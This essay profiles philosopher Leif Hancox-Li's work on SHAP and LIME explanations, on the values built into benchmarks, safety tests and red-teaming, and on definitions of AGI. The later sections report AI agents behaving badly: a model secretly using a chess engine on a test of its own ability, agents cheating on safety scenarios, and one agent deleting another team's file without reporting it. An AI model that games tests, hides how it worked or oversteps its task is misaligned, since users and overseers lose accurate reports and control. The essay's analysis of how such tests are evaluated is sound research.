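# Leif Hancox-Li on the values in AI evaluation and in the idea of artificial general intelligence

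## Career, key concepts and the work on explaining machine learning models

Leif Hancox-Li is a philosopher of science who works on machine learning in industry. Their papers, mostly co-authored, concern choices that engineers usually treat as technical: which explanation of a model's output to accept, which test to score a model on, and what to count as intelligence. Hancox-Li and their co-authors argue that these choices rest partly on judgments about what matters and to whom, and that people should make those judgments openly.

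Hancox-Li earned a physics degree at the University of Chicago in 2007 and a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, with a dissertation on mathematical modelling in quantum field theory. They then taught writing at the University of Southern California, became a technical writer, and in 2019 joined the American bank Capital One. There they moved into data science, built tools to explain the bank's models, and later led its evaluation of language models. PhilSci Archive, a preprint server for philosophy of science, lists their 2016 paper on field theory and their 2020 paper on machine learning. By 2024 they were at Vijil, a company that helps businesses build AI agents they can trust. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin,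 Graziul and colleagues, both give Vijil as Hancox-Li's affiliation. Both papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of abilities.

### Five terms

A choice is *value-laden* when it depends on ethical, social or political judgments about what matters, even if the people making it present it as purely technical. For example, a newspaper that ranks cities by "liveability" has to decide how much a short commute counts against cheap rent, and measurement can't settle that. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which Hancox-Li wrote with Borhane Blili-Hamelin, distinguishes the claim that science is value-laden from the point, already accepted by many scientists, that ethics can outweigh the value of a research project. The dispute over value neutrality starts when ethical, social or political values enter the scientific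 decisions themselves.

*Epistemic values* are standards that concern getting at the truth, such as accuracy and reliability, rather than what people ought to do. A kitchen thermometer meets them if it consistently reads 70 degrees when the roast is at 70.

A *thick concept* both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a neighbour healthy is describing the neighbour's body and also judging its condition to be good. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think intelligence is also a thick concept, and much of their later work depends on this view.

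*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A sensible smoke alarm manufacturer, for example, accepts some false alarms over burnt toast because missing a fire can kill people. Philosophers who emphasize inductive risk argue that wherever errors have bad consequences for people, those consequences should affect how much evidence one demands.

*Sociotechnical* means concerning both a technology and the people, institutions and setting involved in building and using it. For example, the effect of a speed camera depends on its optics, the fines, the courts and whether drivers know where it is.

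### How feature importance methods work

Many models are too complicated for anyone to see why they produced a given output. A feature importance method scores how much each input, or "feature", contributed. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated model around a single data point. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

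The rule treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. Start from the model's average prediction, fill in the features in some order, and note how far the prediction moves at each step. Do this for every possible order, then average the moves that belong to each feature. In symbols, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

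where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the prediction with only the features in $S$ filled in.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 10% chance of default for the average loan applicant. For one particular applicant, it predicts 16% with only their low income filled in, 14% with only their high debt, and 30% with both. Adding income first attributes 6 points to income and 14 to debt, while adding debt first attributes 4 points to debt and 16 to income. Averaging over the two orders gives 11 points for income and 9 for debt, which add up to the 20-point gap between this applicant's prediction and the average applicant's.

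Low income alone raises the prediction by 6 points, and high debt alone raises it by 4. The remaining 10 points arise only when the two occur together, but the rule splits them equally between the two, so nobody could recover this joint effect from the final scores.

### Robustness and real patterns

In 2018 the computer scientists David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola slightly changed the inputs to some black-box models and compared the explanations before and after. The LIME and Shapley explanations often changed drastically even though the predictions stayed stable. In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) asks whether this instability matters.

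Robustness here means that similar inputs get similar explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives a measure of its absence, which it credits to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of importance scores for input $x$. $L$ is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, over all other inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, so a large $L$ means the explanation is fragile.

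Suppose two loan applicants have identical files except that one earns $100 a year more (the figures are again invented). If the standard deviation of income is $20,000, they are 0.005 standard deviations apart. The model gives both the same risk, 16 points above average, and the bank declines both. The first applicant's explanation attributes 12 of those points to income and 4 to card debt, while the second's attributes 3 to income and 13 to card debt. The two sets of scores differ by $\sqrt{9^2+9^2}\approx 12.7$ points, so $L$ is at least $12.7/0.005$, or about 2,500, even though the predictions are the same. As a result, the first applicant looks for better-paid work and the second pays down a credit card, although nothing in their circumstances warrants the difference.

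Hancox-Li argues that how desirable robustness is depends on what one wants explained. An explanation may aim only to show how a particular model turned a given input into its output, or it may aim to capture what they call real patterns, a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. These are regularities in the world that the model has picked up, such as the tendency of people who repaid past loans to repay the next one, and they need not be causal. On this view, robustness is desirable to the extent that the explanation is meant to capture real patterns.

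The link between robustness and reality comes from an older idea in the philosophy of science, often traced to the biologist Richard Levins, that a result is more likely to be real if several partly independent methods agree on it than if it depends on a single method. If the methods make different assumptions, the result doesn't depend on any one assumption. Small measurement errors can't have produced a result that still holds when the data change slightly. Agreement also makes error less likely, because three independent methods that are each wrong one time in five will all be wrong together less than one time in a hundred.

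This notion is wider than the one in the formula. Hancox-Li calls an explanation "derivationally" robust if one can generate it in several at least partly independent ways, and treats instability under small changes as one way to fall short of that. The difference matters because a useless method that returned "income, 100%" for every applicant would score a perfect $L=0$. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. Agreement between methods is better evidence, but only to the extent that the methods are independent, and models trained on the same data share that data's errors. In a footnote, Hancox-Li leaves open in what sense such models could count as independent.

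The question matters because of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many models can fit the same data about equally well while differing greatly in their internal workings, and so in the explanations they support. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin built a set of such models from the reoffending data associated with COMPAS, a criminal-justice algorithm. In models where race mattered more, criminal history mattered less. An analyst could accurately report that race mattered little in one of these models, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that race matters little in the data.

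For some purposes that mistake is harmless. An engineer who only wants to check that a model does its arithmetic as designed can work with a fragile explanation. An engineer who wants to improve the next version needs to know which patterns are there to exploit, and so does a doctor looking for hypotheses. The person whom the bank turned down is the most interesting case, since they are likely to hear the explanation as a justification. Hancox-Li says that if someone gave them one explanation, with no hint that a hundred others would have served as well, they would feel that crucial information was missing. (They concede that an audience of seasoned data scientists may not need the disclosure.)

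Rudin welcomes the existence of many equally accurate models because an expert can choose one that fits what is known about the domain. Hancox-Li agrees, provided there is an expert and the expert's constraints are based on reality. But the organisation also gets to choose, and to protect its reputation it can pick the model whose explanation gives race and gender the least weight. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard because the organisation benefits from the choice, while the people it makes decisions about are given a misleading explanation.

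There is experimental evidence that the choice of explanation can sway people. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani surveyed people, who considered race and gender improper grounds for a bail decision. They then generated explanations of a single black-box model, all about equally faithful to its predictions. Some cited race and gender, and others left them out. Participants found the explanations without those factors much more acceptable. Hancox-Li has no figures on how often firms choose explanations this way, so the argument rests on their incentives to do so, which seem strong enough in lending and criminal justice to take seriously.

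### When the model itself is unstable

An explanation can also be both unstable and correct. Suppose the bank's model is a decision tree with a cut at an income of $40,050, and the two applicants earn $40,000 and $40,100. They follow different branches, so a faithful explanation has to differ between them even if both branches end in the same risk. Explanations of models without visible cuts can be unstable for a similar reason. The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, and any faithful account of the slope must vary with it.

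One of Hancox-Li's worries is that unstable explanations misdescribe the black box, because we normally expect a black box to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways. Instability counts against the explainer if the model meets that expectation. Otherwise the model itself needs fixing, and smoothing the explanation would hide the fault. Real patterns can also change abruptly. If a benefit stops at a fixed income, for example, an explanation that jumps at the cut-off is correct. Hancox-Li allows an exception for chaotic systems, but the exception ought to be wider. Robustness is a sign of a real pattern when there is a separate reason to expect the pattern to be smooth.

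Later technical work supports dividing the blame this way. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that local smoothness in a model promotes locally robust explanations, with guarantees that cover SHAP. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the drift of an explanation by multiplying the sensitivity of the model's output to its input by the sensitivity of the explanation to that output. The choice of measure has also come into question. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several measures, including one that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output and so penalizes an explanation less for jumping where the prediction jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) records a proposed axiom that requires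 one finite $L$ to hold for every pair of inputs, a condition that no faithful explanation of the decision tree above could satisfy.

The instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found persists. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with a third method, DeepLIFT, on datasets that included one from banking and one on home-equity credit. LIME and SHAP scored so much lower on robustness that the paper's main analysis excluded them.

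*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) tested how sorting numerical features into bins, so that an age of 37 becomes "30 to 39", affects SHAP and LIME scores. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, the sizes of the scores changed by up to 59 times the noise from the method's own random sampling. The ranking of the features barely changed, with a median rank correlation that never fell below 0.979 and the same top three features throughout. Binning would therefore make no noticeable difference to someone who wants a shortlist of what mattered, but it could badly mislead someone who reads the scores as amounts ("your income added 11 points"). Because binning changes only how one represents an applicant, the result bears more on Hancox-Li's wider notion of robustness than on the formula. It also suggests that their question about purpose needs finer distinctions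 than "real patterns or not", since two people looking for the same pattern may read different things from the same chart.

### What the scoring methods take for granted

In 2021 Hancox-Li turned from one desirable property of explanations to how the field decides which properties are desirable. Their co-author was I. Elizabeth Kumar, then a doctoral student at the University of Utah. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already shown that Shapley values have mathematical problems as measures of feature importance, and that fixing these problems introduces further complications. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) ask whose idea of a good explanation the mathematics reflects. The paper won the best paper award at that year's FAccT, a conference on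 fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (interview with Kumar in Arthur's *introducing our 2021 research fellows*, 2021).

Hancox-Li and Kumar approach the question through feminist epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge that studies how people's social position affects what they come to know. One of its ideas is that knowledge is situated, meaning that everyone knows things from a particular point of view, and claims to neutrality usually conceal one. Another is that people with the least power often notice things that the powerful miss. Neither idea implies that all views are equally good, and Hancox-Li and Kumar still hold that some are "less false" than others. They use the term "epistemic values" broadly, to include anything a method's designers regard as a mark of good knowledge, not just accuracy and reliability.

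They discuss universality at the greatest length. The designers of SHAP started from axioms, properties that any explanation supposedly should have, and justified the method by proving that only Shapley values satisfy all of them. That proof justifies the method only to the extent that the axioms are justified. Game theorists had described some of these axioms, even in their original setting, as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". The evidence from users varies by task. One study found SHAP of little help to data scientists looking for obvious problems in their data, while another found that its explanations fit human intuition well.

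One axiom requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. This suits a linear model with independent inputs, where each feature makes a separate contribution. In the loan example, however, it means that the 10 points from the combination of low income and high debt are absorbed into the separate scores for income and debt. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that designers have chosen something easy to compute and read over the actual complexity of the data, and that talk of rigour hides this choice. They don't say the axiom is always wrong to impose.

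A less obvious value is the preference for the model over the data. Computing $v(S)$ requires substitutes for the missing features. To hide an applicant's income, one can draw a substitute from all applicants, whatever their debts (the "interventional" option), or only from applicants with similar debts (the "observational" one). SHAP's developers call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and recommend the first for most applications. In their test case, a loan model, they set one feature at a time to its average and measured how far an applicant's risk fell. Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that real applicants can seldom change one thing without changing others.

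This criticism of the test is right, but it doesn't show that observational scores would serve applicants any better. How debt varies with income across a population doesn't predict how one person's debts will change after a pay rise. Predicting that requires a causal model, which neither option supplies. Observational scores can also give credit to a feature the model never uses, such as a postcode, only because it correlates with one the model does use. This is a nuisance for an engineer looking for a bug, but an auditor who suspects that income is standing in for race may be looking for exactly this kind of correlation.

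Hancox-Li and Kumar also point to the value programmers place on modularity, which means packaging a method so that anyone can run it without knowing how it works. They can cite a user study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists trusted the charts produced by SHAP, a tool meant to help people understand models, although many could not describe what the charts showed.

To address these complaints, Hancox-Li and Kumar propose that researchers test explanations on particular groups of users with real problems, instead of collecting ratings from crowd workers who have little idea what the predictions are for. They want people subject to automated decisions about housing or health care, especially those with the least power, to help design the explanations. They also want charts to show uncertainty, for instance by blurring the scores of strongly correlated features or placing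 several explanations side by side. Finally, they argue that explanation should be more of an exchange. Their example is Gamut, an interactive system for exploring one class of models, which users liked and wanted to try on their own data. Hancox-Li and Kumar would go further and let users help design the explanation method.

Hancox-Li had noted a problem in 2020 with the advice to display several explanations at once. When Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let people explore different explanations, most of them didn't trust it. Reducing trust may be the aim when the user is an overconfident data scientist, but it is less clear how it would help someone who has just been refused a loan.

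### How much of this needs feminist epistemology

Most of the paper would follow from a simpler premise, that explanations serve users with different needs. That premise is enough to reject a single list of axioms for all occasions, to object to the loan experiment, and to ask for better user studies. The point about additivity requires only arithmetic. In the interview with Arthur, Kumar describes the paper as drawing on fairly basic observations from feminist theory, that knowledge is situated and that people see the world differently.

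Feminist epistemology adds the question of who decides what users need. Without it, a bank's data scientists could list the users, guess at their needs and build a method for each. The theory gives a reason to expect those guesses to be wrong in a consistent direction, because few of the people guessing have been subject to a model's decisions themselves. It also encourages doubt about where an explanation should stop. Kumar suggests that an explanation might cover who trained the model, how they collected the data and what they were trying to achieve. Hancox-Li came close to this in 2020 without feminist theory, by arguing that accountability should extend to the process of developing a model.

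The claim about who sees more is also the paper's least supported. Hancox-Li and Kumar draw their cases from the natural sciences, such as Barbara McClintock's work on maize genetics, and say only that studies with marginalised groups "may be" particularly helpful. A study could test the claim directly by giving the same explanations to declined applicants and to the bank's analysts, then counting the problems each group finds.

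Their advice on benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring and comparing methods, is stronger than either premise supports. They want researchers to use benchmarks for explanations "with extreme caution" or not at all. But if different users need different things, the natural response is to create several benchmarks, each tied to a use, and the paper doesn't rule out a benchmark that declined applicants helped to write.

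## How values enter benchmarks, safety tests and red-teaming

After cautioning researchers about benchmarks for explanations, Hancox-Li turned to benchmarks in general, meaning any dataset or set of tasks with a metric for scoring AI systems. In *Making Intelligence*, a paper from the 2023 FAccT conference, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare benchmarks with IQ tests and argue that neither can be free of ethical, social or political values. They draw much of the argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who examined how antiracist and feminist studies of IQ challenge the idea that science is value-neutral.

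Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li start from the sense of intelligence in which one person or program has more of it than another. In that sense it is a thick concept, since the word both describes and praises. IQ tests and benchmarks also do both, because they measure performance and then rank the results. No test can cover every ability, so designers have to decide which abilities are important enough to include, what would show that the test works, and which effects on later research they will accept. Those decisions depend on what people want the test to do outside the laboratory. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that values enter at the design stage, and that designers should state them instead of looking for a neutral design.

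Ranking people doesn't always mean judging them morally, as chess ratings show. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li connect ranking to ethics by defining ethical values broadly, as any considerations about which actions are worth pursuing or which outcomes are worth bringing about. On that definition, even deciding to rate chess players is an ethical choice. This makes their conclusion easier to establish but also more modest, since it doesn't follow that every benchmark contains a hidden, contentious moral view. The premise about thick concepts also matters less than its prominence in the paper suggests, because the designer of a test labelled "Python debugging" still has to choose which bugs to include, even though the test isn't presented as a measure of intelligence.

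### Could statistics define intelligence instead?

One way to avoid the judgments would be to let the data say what intelligence is. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a way to estimate a hidden factor that accounts for this, the general factor or $g$. In its simplest form, person $i$'s standardized score on test $j$ is

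$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$ and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $g$, two tests correlate at the product of their $\lambda$s. A vocabulary test with 0.8 and a puzzle test with 0.7, for instance, would correlate at 0.56. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the $\lambda$s, and then estimate each person's $g$.

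The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found $g$ in data from 31 non-Western nations. They propose that researchers study $g$ instead of "intelligence", whose meaning varies between and within cultures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have two replies. The first is that $g$ covers only the most general of three levels that intelligence researchers study. Below that level are families of abilities, such as working memory, and single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits. Researchers disagree about how many families there are and what belongs in each, and some worry that $g$ itself changes with the set of tests used. Most AI benchmarks belong to the two lower levels.

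Second, they reply that no statistic can establish why a factor is worth measuring. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify children with learning difficulties. British schools later used such tests to send some pupils into longer, more academic courses and others into shorter ones. Doctors use cognitive tests to detect dementia. Each use helps determine which abilities the test has to cover.

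A defender of $g$ could accept all this. Whether a common factor exists is an empirical question, and the evidence from 31 nations bears on it regardless of anyone's values. The value judgment comes later, when someone praises the factor by calling it "intelligence" or uses it to decide which school a child attends.

### Choosing and weighting the tasks

SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averages results on eight tasks into a single score. Its designers wanted to measure progress towards "general-purpose" language understanding. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that nobody can build a benchmark for everything, and that the eight tasks seemed to have been chosen for convenience. For the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), the designers instead chose uses of language models that they considered socially significant, and scored models on several metrics for each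 use. They called their choices contested and listed what they had left out. HELM includes a task on detecting toxic language, which SuperGLUE lacks.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter.

| | Coding | Toxicity detection | Equal weights | 80/20 for coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 84 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 76 |

Model A overtakes model B once coding counts for more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the total. The scores don't determine whether coding should count for that much. A software company and a forum moderator could reasonably buy different models based on the same table. Weighting the two tasks equally is also a decision, because it treats them as equally important.

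Designers of current benchmarks make such choices too, sometimes openly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks that select occupations by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, including chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. This selection is sensible if the aim is to track the most advanced models, but a city planning office would learn little from the benchmark.

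Task choice would matter less if scores on different tasks were strongly correlated, and this is the best objection to this part of the argument. Suppose two teams each pick eight tasks, with no overlap, and standardized scores on any two of the sixteen correlate at $r=0.8$ across models. The two teams' averages then correlate at

$$\frac{8r}{1+7r}=\frac{6.4}{6.6}\approx 0.97$$

so their leaderboards would be nearly identical even if the teams disagreed about everything that matters.

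The objection works well when the models differ widely in ability, but less well among the few best models, which a buyer is usually choosing between. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example from the Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The correlation also covers only tasks that somebody has already turned into a benchmark, and these tend to be easy to grade.

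### What a score is valid for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, such as in real use. Machine learning researchers often check neither. They hold back part of a dataset, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-back part, which shows only that the model works on similar data.

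IQ researchers point out that test scores predict health, education and occupation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that these outcomes count as confirmation because people care about them. They list other kinds of validity, such as agreement with accepted measures and performance outside the laboratory, and argue that only practical goals can settle which to put first. The same goes for AI. Computer vision models rely on texture to recognize objects much more than people do. The usual benchmarks don't penalize this, and whether they should depends on whether anyone needs a machine that sees as people do.

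Epoch AI has tested how well its own index predicts useful work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. None met it. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. An employer with similar work who relied on the index would have treated them as interchangeable.

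One shouldn't make too much of the 17 points. The work comes from a single employer, and an earlier round in October used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In that round the two models' predecessors tied at 65%. Meanwhile, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Kan and colleagues' benchmark. Like intelligence, "real work" is not a single thing, so a test can have good external validity for one office and poor validity for another.

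The scoring rule is also a choice. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the items on a grading list. All of the work would still have needed revision or rejection if a human had submitted it, so counting only acceptable work would have turned the 65% into zero. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, which left 22% of runs empty, and then reported this as a finding about the models. The zero is the figure to use when deciding whether to hand over a job, while the 65% is better for tracking progress. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes the remaining set harder than the job as a whole.

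### Path dependence

Path dependence occurs when early choices reinforce themselves by making later alternatives harder to adopt. If a school gives pupils with high IQ scores better teaching, they will probably do better later, and their success will seem to confirm the test. Similarly, a teacher who wrongly believes that black pupils have less potential may discourage them, which then lowers their scores.

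Benchmarks influence developers similarly. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues observed that seven of the eight tasks they counted in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are particularly good with sequences. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this choice of tasks helped transformers become dominant. Once an approach is ahead, it attracts researchers, software and suitable hardware, and competing approaches become harder to work on.

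This is the most speculative part of the paper. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that nobody knows whether Bayesian models, which are built on explicit probabilities, would have done as well with the same resources. That uncertainty isn't evidence that the field missed a better path. They distinguish comparing models as they are from comparing them as they would be after equal investment. Someone choosing a model today needs the first comparison, while a funding agency might prefer the second, though nobody can run it.

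The analogy with IQ is closest where a benchmark changes people. If developers train systems to sort photographs into men and women, some people may adjust how they look so that the systems classify them correctly. Later photographs will then fit the categories better than earlier ones, and the categories will seem more natural than they were.

### The recommendations and their limit

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark designers to document the values behind their tasks and standards of validity, and the likely effects on the field. They suggest that conferences give ethics reviewers guidelines on these matters and publish lists of papers that handle them well. They think path dependence requires changes in how institutions fund and reward research, because individual researchers can't undo it. They concede that nobody yet knows how ethics review of benchmarks affects what researchers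 do.

Benchmarks often lack even basic documentation. When Epoch reported its latest benchmark reviews in October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Four more came with too little information for a verdict.

The paper also argues that, because science has to produce reliable knowledge, only epistemic values should decide how to judge the results once designers have answered the background questions. This rules out changing the weights because someone dislikes the winner.

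Given this limit, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can agree with critics that a score on a fixed task is a plain fact. If a model solves 90 of 100 coding problems, that is true whatever anyone thinks of coding. Their claim is about the choice of those 100 problems and the inference from the score to the conclusion that the model is better than another.

The limit is harder to apply when people see the results and then start arguing about what the task was. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a small experiment with OpenAI's Astra. The instructions described a test of "your ability" to play chess, and the model had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 runs without saying so. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in 1 of 10 runs.

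How often Astra used the engine is a fact under either wording, but whether the first 20 runs were cheating depends on how much unstated intent a model ought to pick up. Hoang thinks the original wording was ambiguous. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that a safe model has to do what was intended without anyone first searching for the right phrasing. Hoang's point is decisive if the test is whether a model knowingly breaks rules, and Long's is if the test is whether one can leave it unsupervised. The testers need to say in advance which test they are running.

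### Safety tests

The same argument applies to safety tests, where mistakes can do more harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026, is a useful example because it is large and the company is fairly open about the choices behind it.

Gray Swan's own researchers decide what to test. They have written 17 benchmarks and sort the risks into nine areas. They class four as catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five as general, including bias and data protection. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. That protects the scores but prevents outsiders from checking the items for ambiguities like the one in the chess instructions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself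 under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

Test designers also choose what counts as failure. The tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios. An agent fails if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and filed no report. Most people would call that a failure, but only because they already think an agent should look out for people other than its user.

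By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Asking only whether a model ever cheats gives the same answer for rates of 0.8% and 62.8%. That question is too crude for choosing between models, but it may be the right one for someone who needs a guarantee that a model never cheats.

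A less visible choice in the tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse is to report mainly the chance that a safeguard fails within one attempt. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 attempts would break Astra's safeguards about half the time and Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but Gray Swan also found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A single-attempt figure is more useful for judging the risk of casual misuse than the risk from a determined group.

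Someone also has to decide how much evidence should permit a release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% for cheating, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would pass a 5% limit on the estimate but fail if the whole interval had to be below 5%. Even a model that gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure could have a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. So 100 clean runs leave room for a 3% rate, and ruling out one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Evaluators can calculate how many runs they need once someone has decided which rate is tolerable. That decision involves inductive risk because it depends on how much harm a failure would do, and a rate that is tolerable for tidying files is too high for help with biological weapons.

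The tracker also relies on an assumption about external validity, stated in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The assumption has some support in Anthropic research, cited by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But that is evidence about how training shapes one model, and it doesn't show that a model with a 4% cheating rate is more dangerous in a power station than one with a 1% rate.

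The objection from correlation is also weaker here. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places for not cheating, but Google's newest models are among the strongest at resisting attacks hidden in material an agent reads. Anyone who wants to name the safest model has to decide how much weight to give each danger.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Hancox-Li appears to have published nothing on it, at Vijil or elsewhere, so applying their views to red-teaming means inferring from the benchmark paper.

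Values can enter red-teaming through its organisers' choices. Organisers choose whom to recruit, and people mostly find the faults they know to look for. They also choose what counts as a success and when to stop, and a red team that finds nothing may have been too small. If developers fix what the last team found, a model may get better at passing old tests than at coping with new problems. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on their experience at Microsoft, that many questions about how to conduct red-teaming remain open.

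Blili-Hamelin and several co-authors, not including Hancox-Li, wrote a 2023 policy brief on red-teaming for the research institute Data & Society. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* argues that red-teaming can't by itself deal with the harms AI causes in use and should be one of several forms of accountability.

Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues treat red-teaming as labour and want researchers to study who does it, on what terms and with what psychological harm. They draw on the experience of content moderators, who also face long exposure to disturbing material. Their questions apply to Gray Swan's public contests, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people took part and 1,179 broke through a model's safeguards at least once. Volunteers with the time and skill to take part do not represent the people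 AI systems might harm.

There is a good case for narrow, repeatable tests. A regulator who wants to block a model needs a result that another laboratory can reproduce, not just a red team's unease. A fixed test with a fixed limit also lets developers know in advance what they have to meet, and holds them all to the same standard. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't deny this, and they agree with HELM's designers that a single number can be appropriate when it simplifies a decision, provided people recognize that using one is also a choice.

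Developers can train for a fixed test, and it covers only the harms its writers thought of. It would be sensible to use open-ended red-teaming to find faults, then write repeatable tests for the serious ones, with limits on how much failure is acceptable. Someone would still have to set those limits, and a company with a model to sell has an interest in setting them high.

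## What definitions of AGI assume

*Unsocial Intelligence*, which Blili-Hamelin wrote with Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart of Google Research, extends the argument about benchmarks to definitions of AGI. Existing definitions conflict, and the three don't expect researchers to settle on the right one as they learn more, because they think the conflict is over values.

Intelligence is a thick concept, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour counts as good. People who hope to build AGI also have to decide what is worth building when they define it. Two engineers could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they wanted different machines. Some people define AGI in order to warn against it, and their definitions describe what they fear, which also involves a judgment about what matters.

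### Where the definitions differ

Some definitions tie AGI to economic value. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), reject definitions based on economic value alone and say that the tasks used to define AGI should also include ones people value for other reasons.

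OpenAI's contract with Microsoft went further than the charter. Under the contract, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to a December 2024 report in The Information quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that products such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

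The figure gave the companies a trigger they could write into a contract, though it is useless as an account of intelligence. They needed a trigger because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI, and a high one would keep those rights in force for longer. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies dropped the clause in a new deal in April 2026, according to The Decoder.

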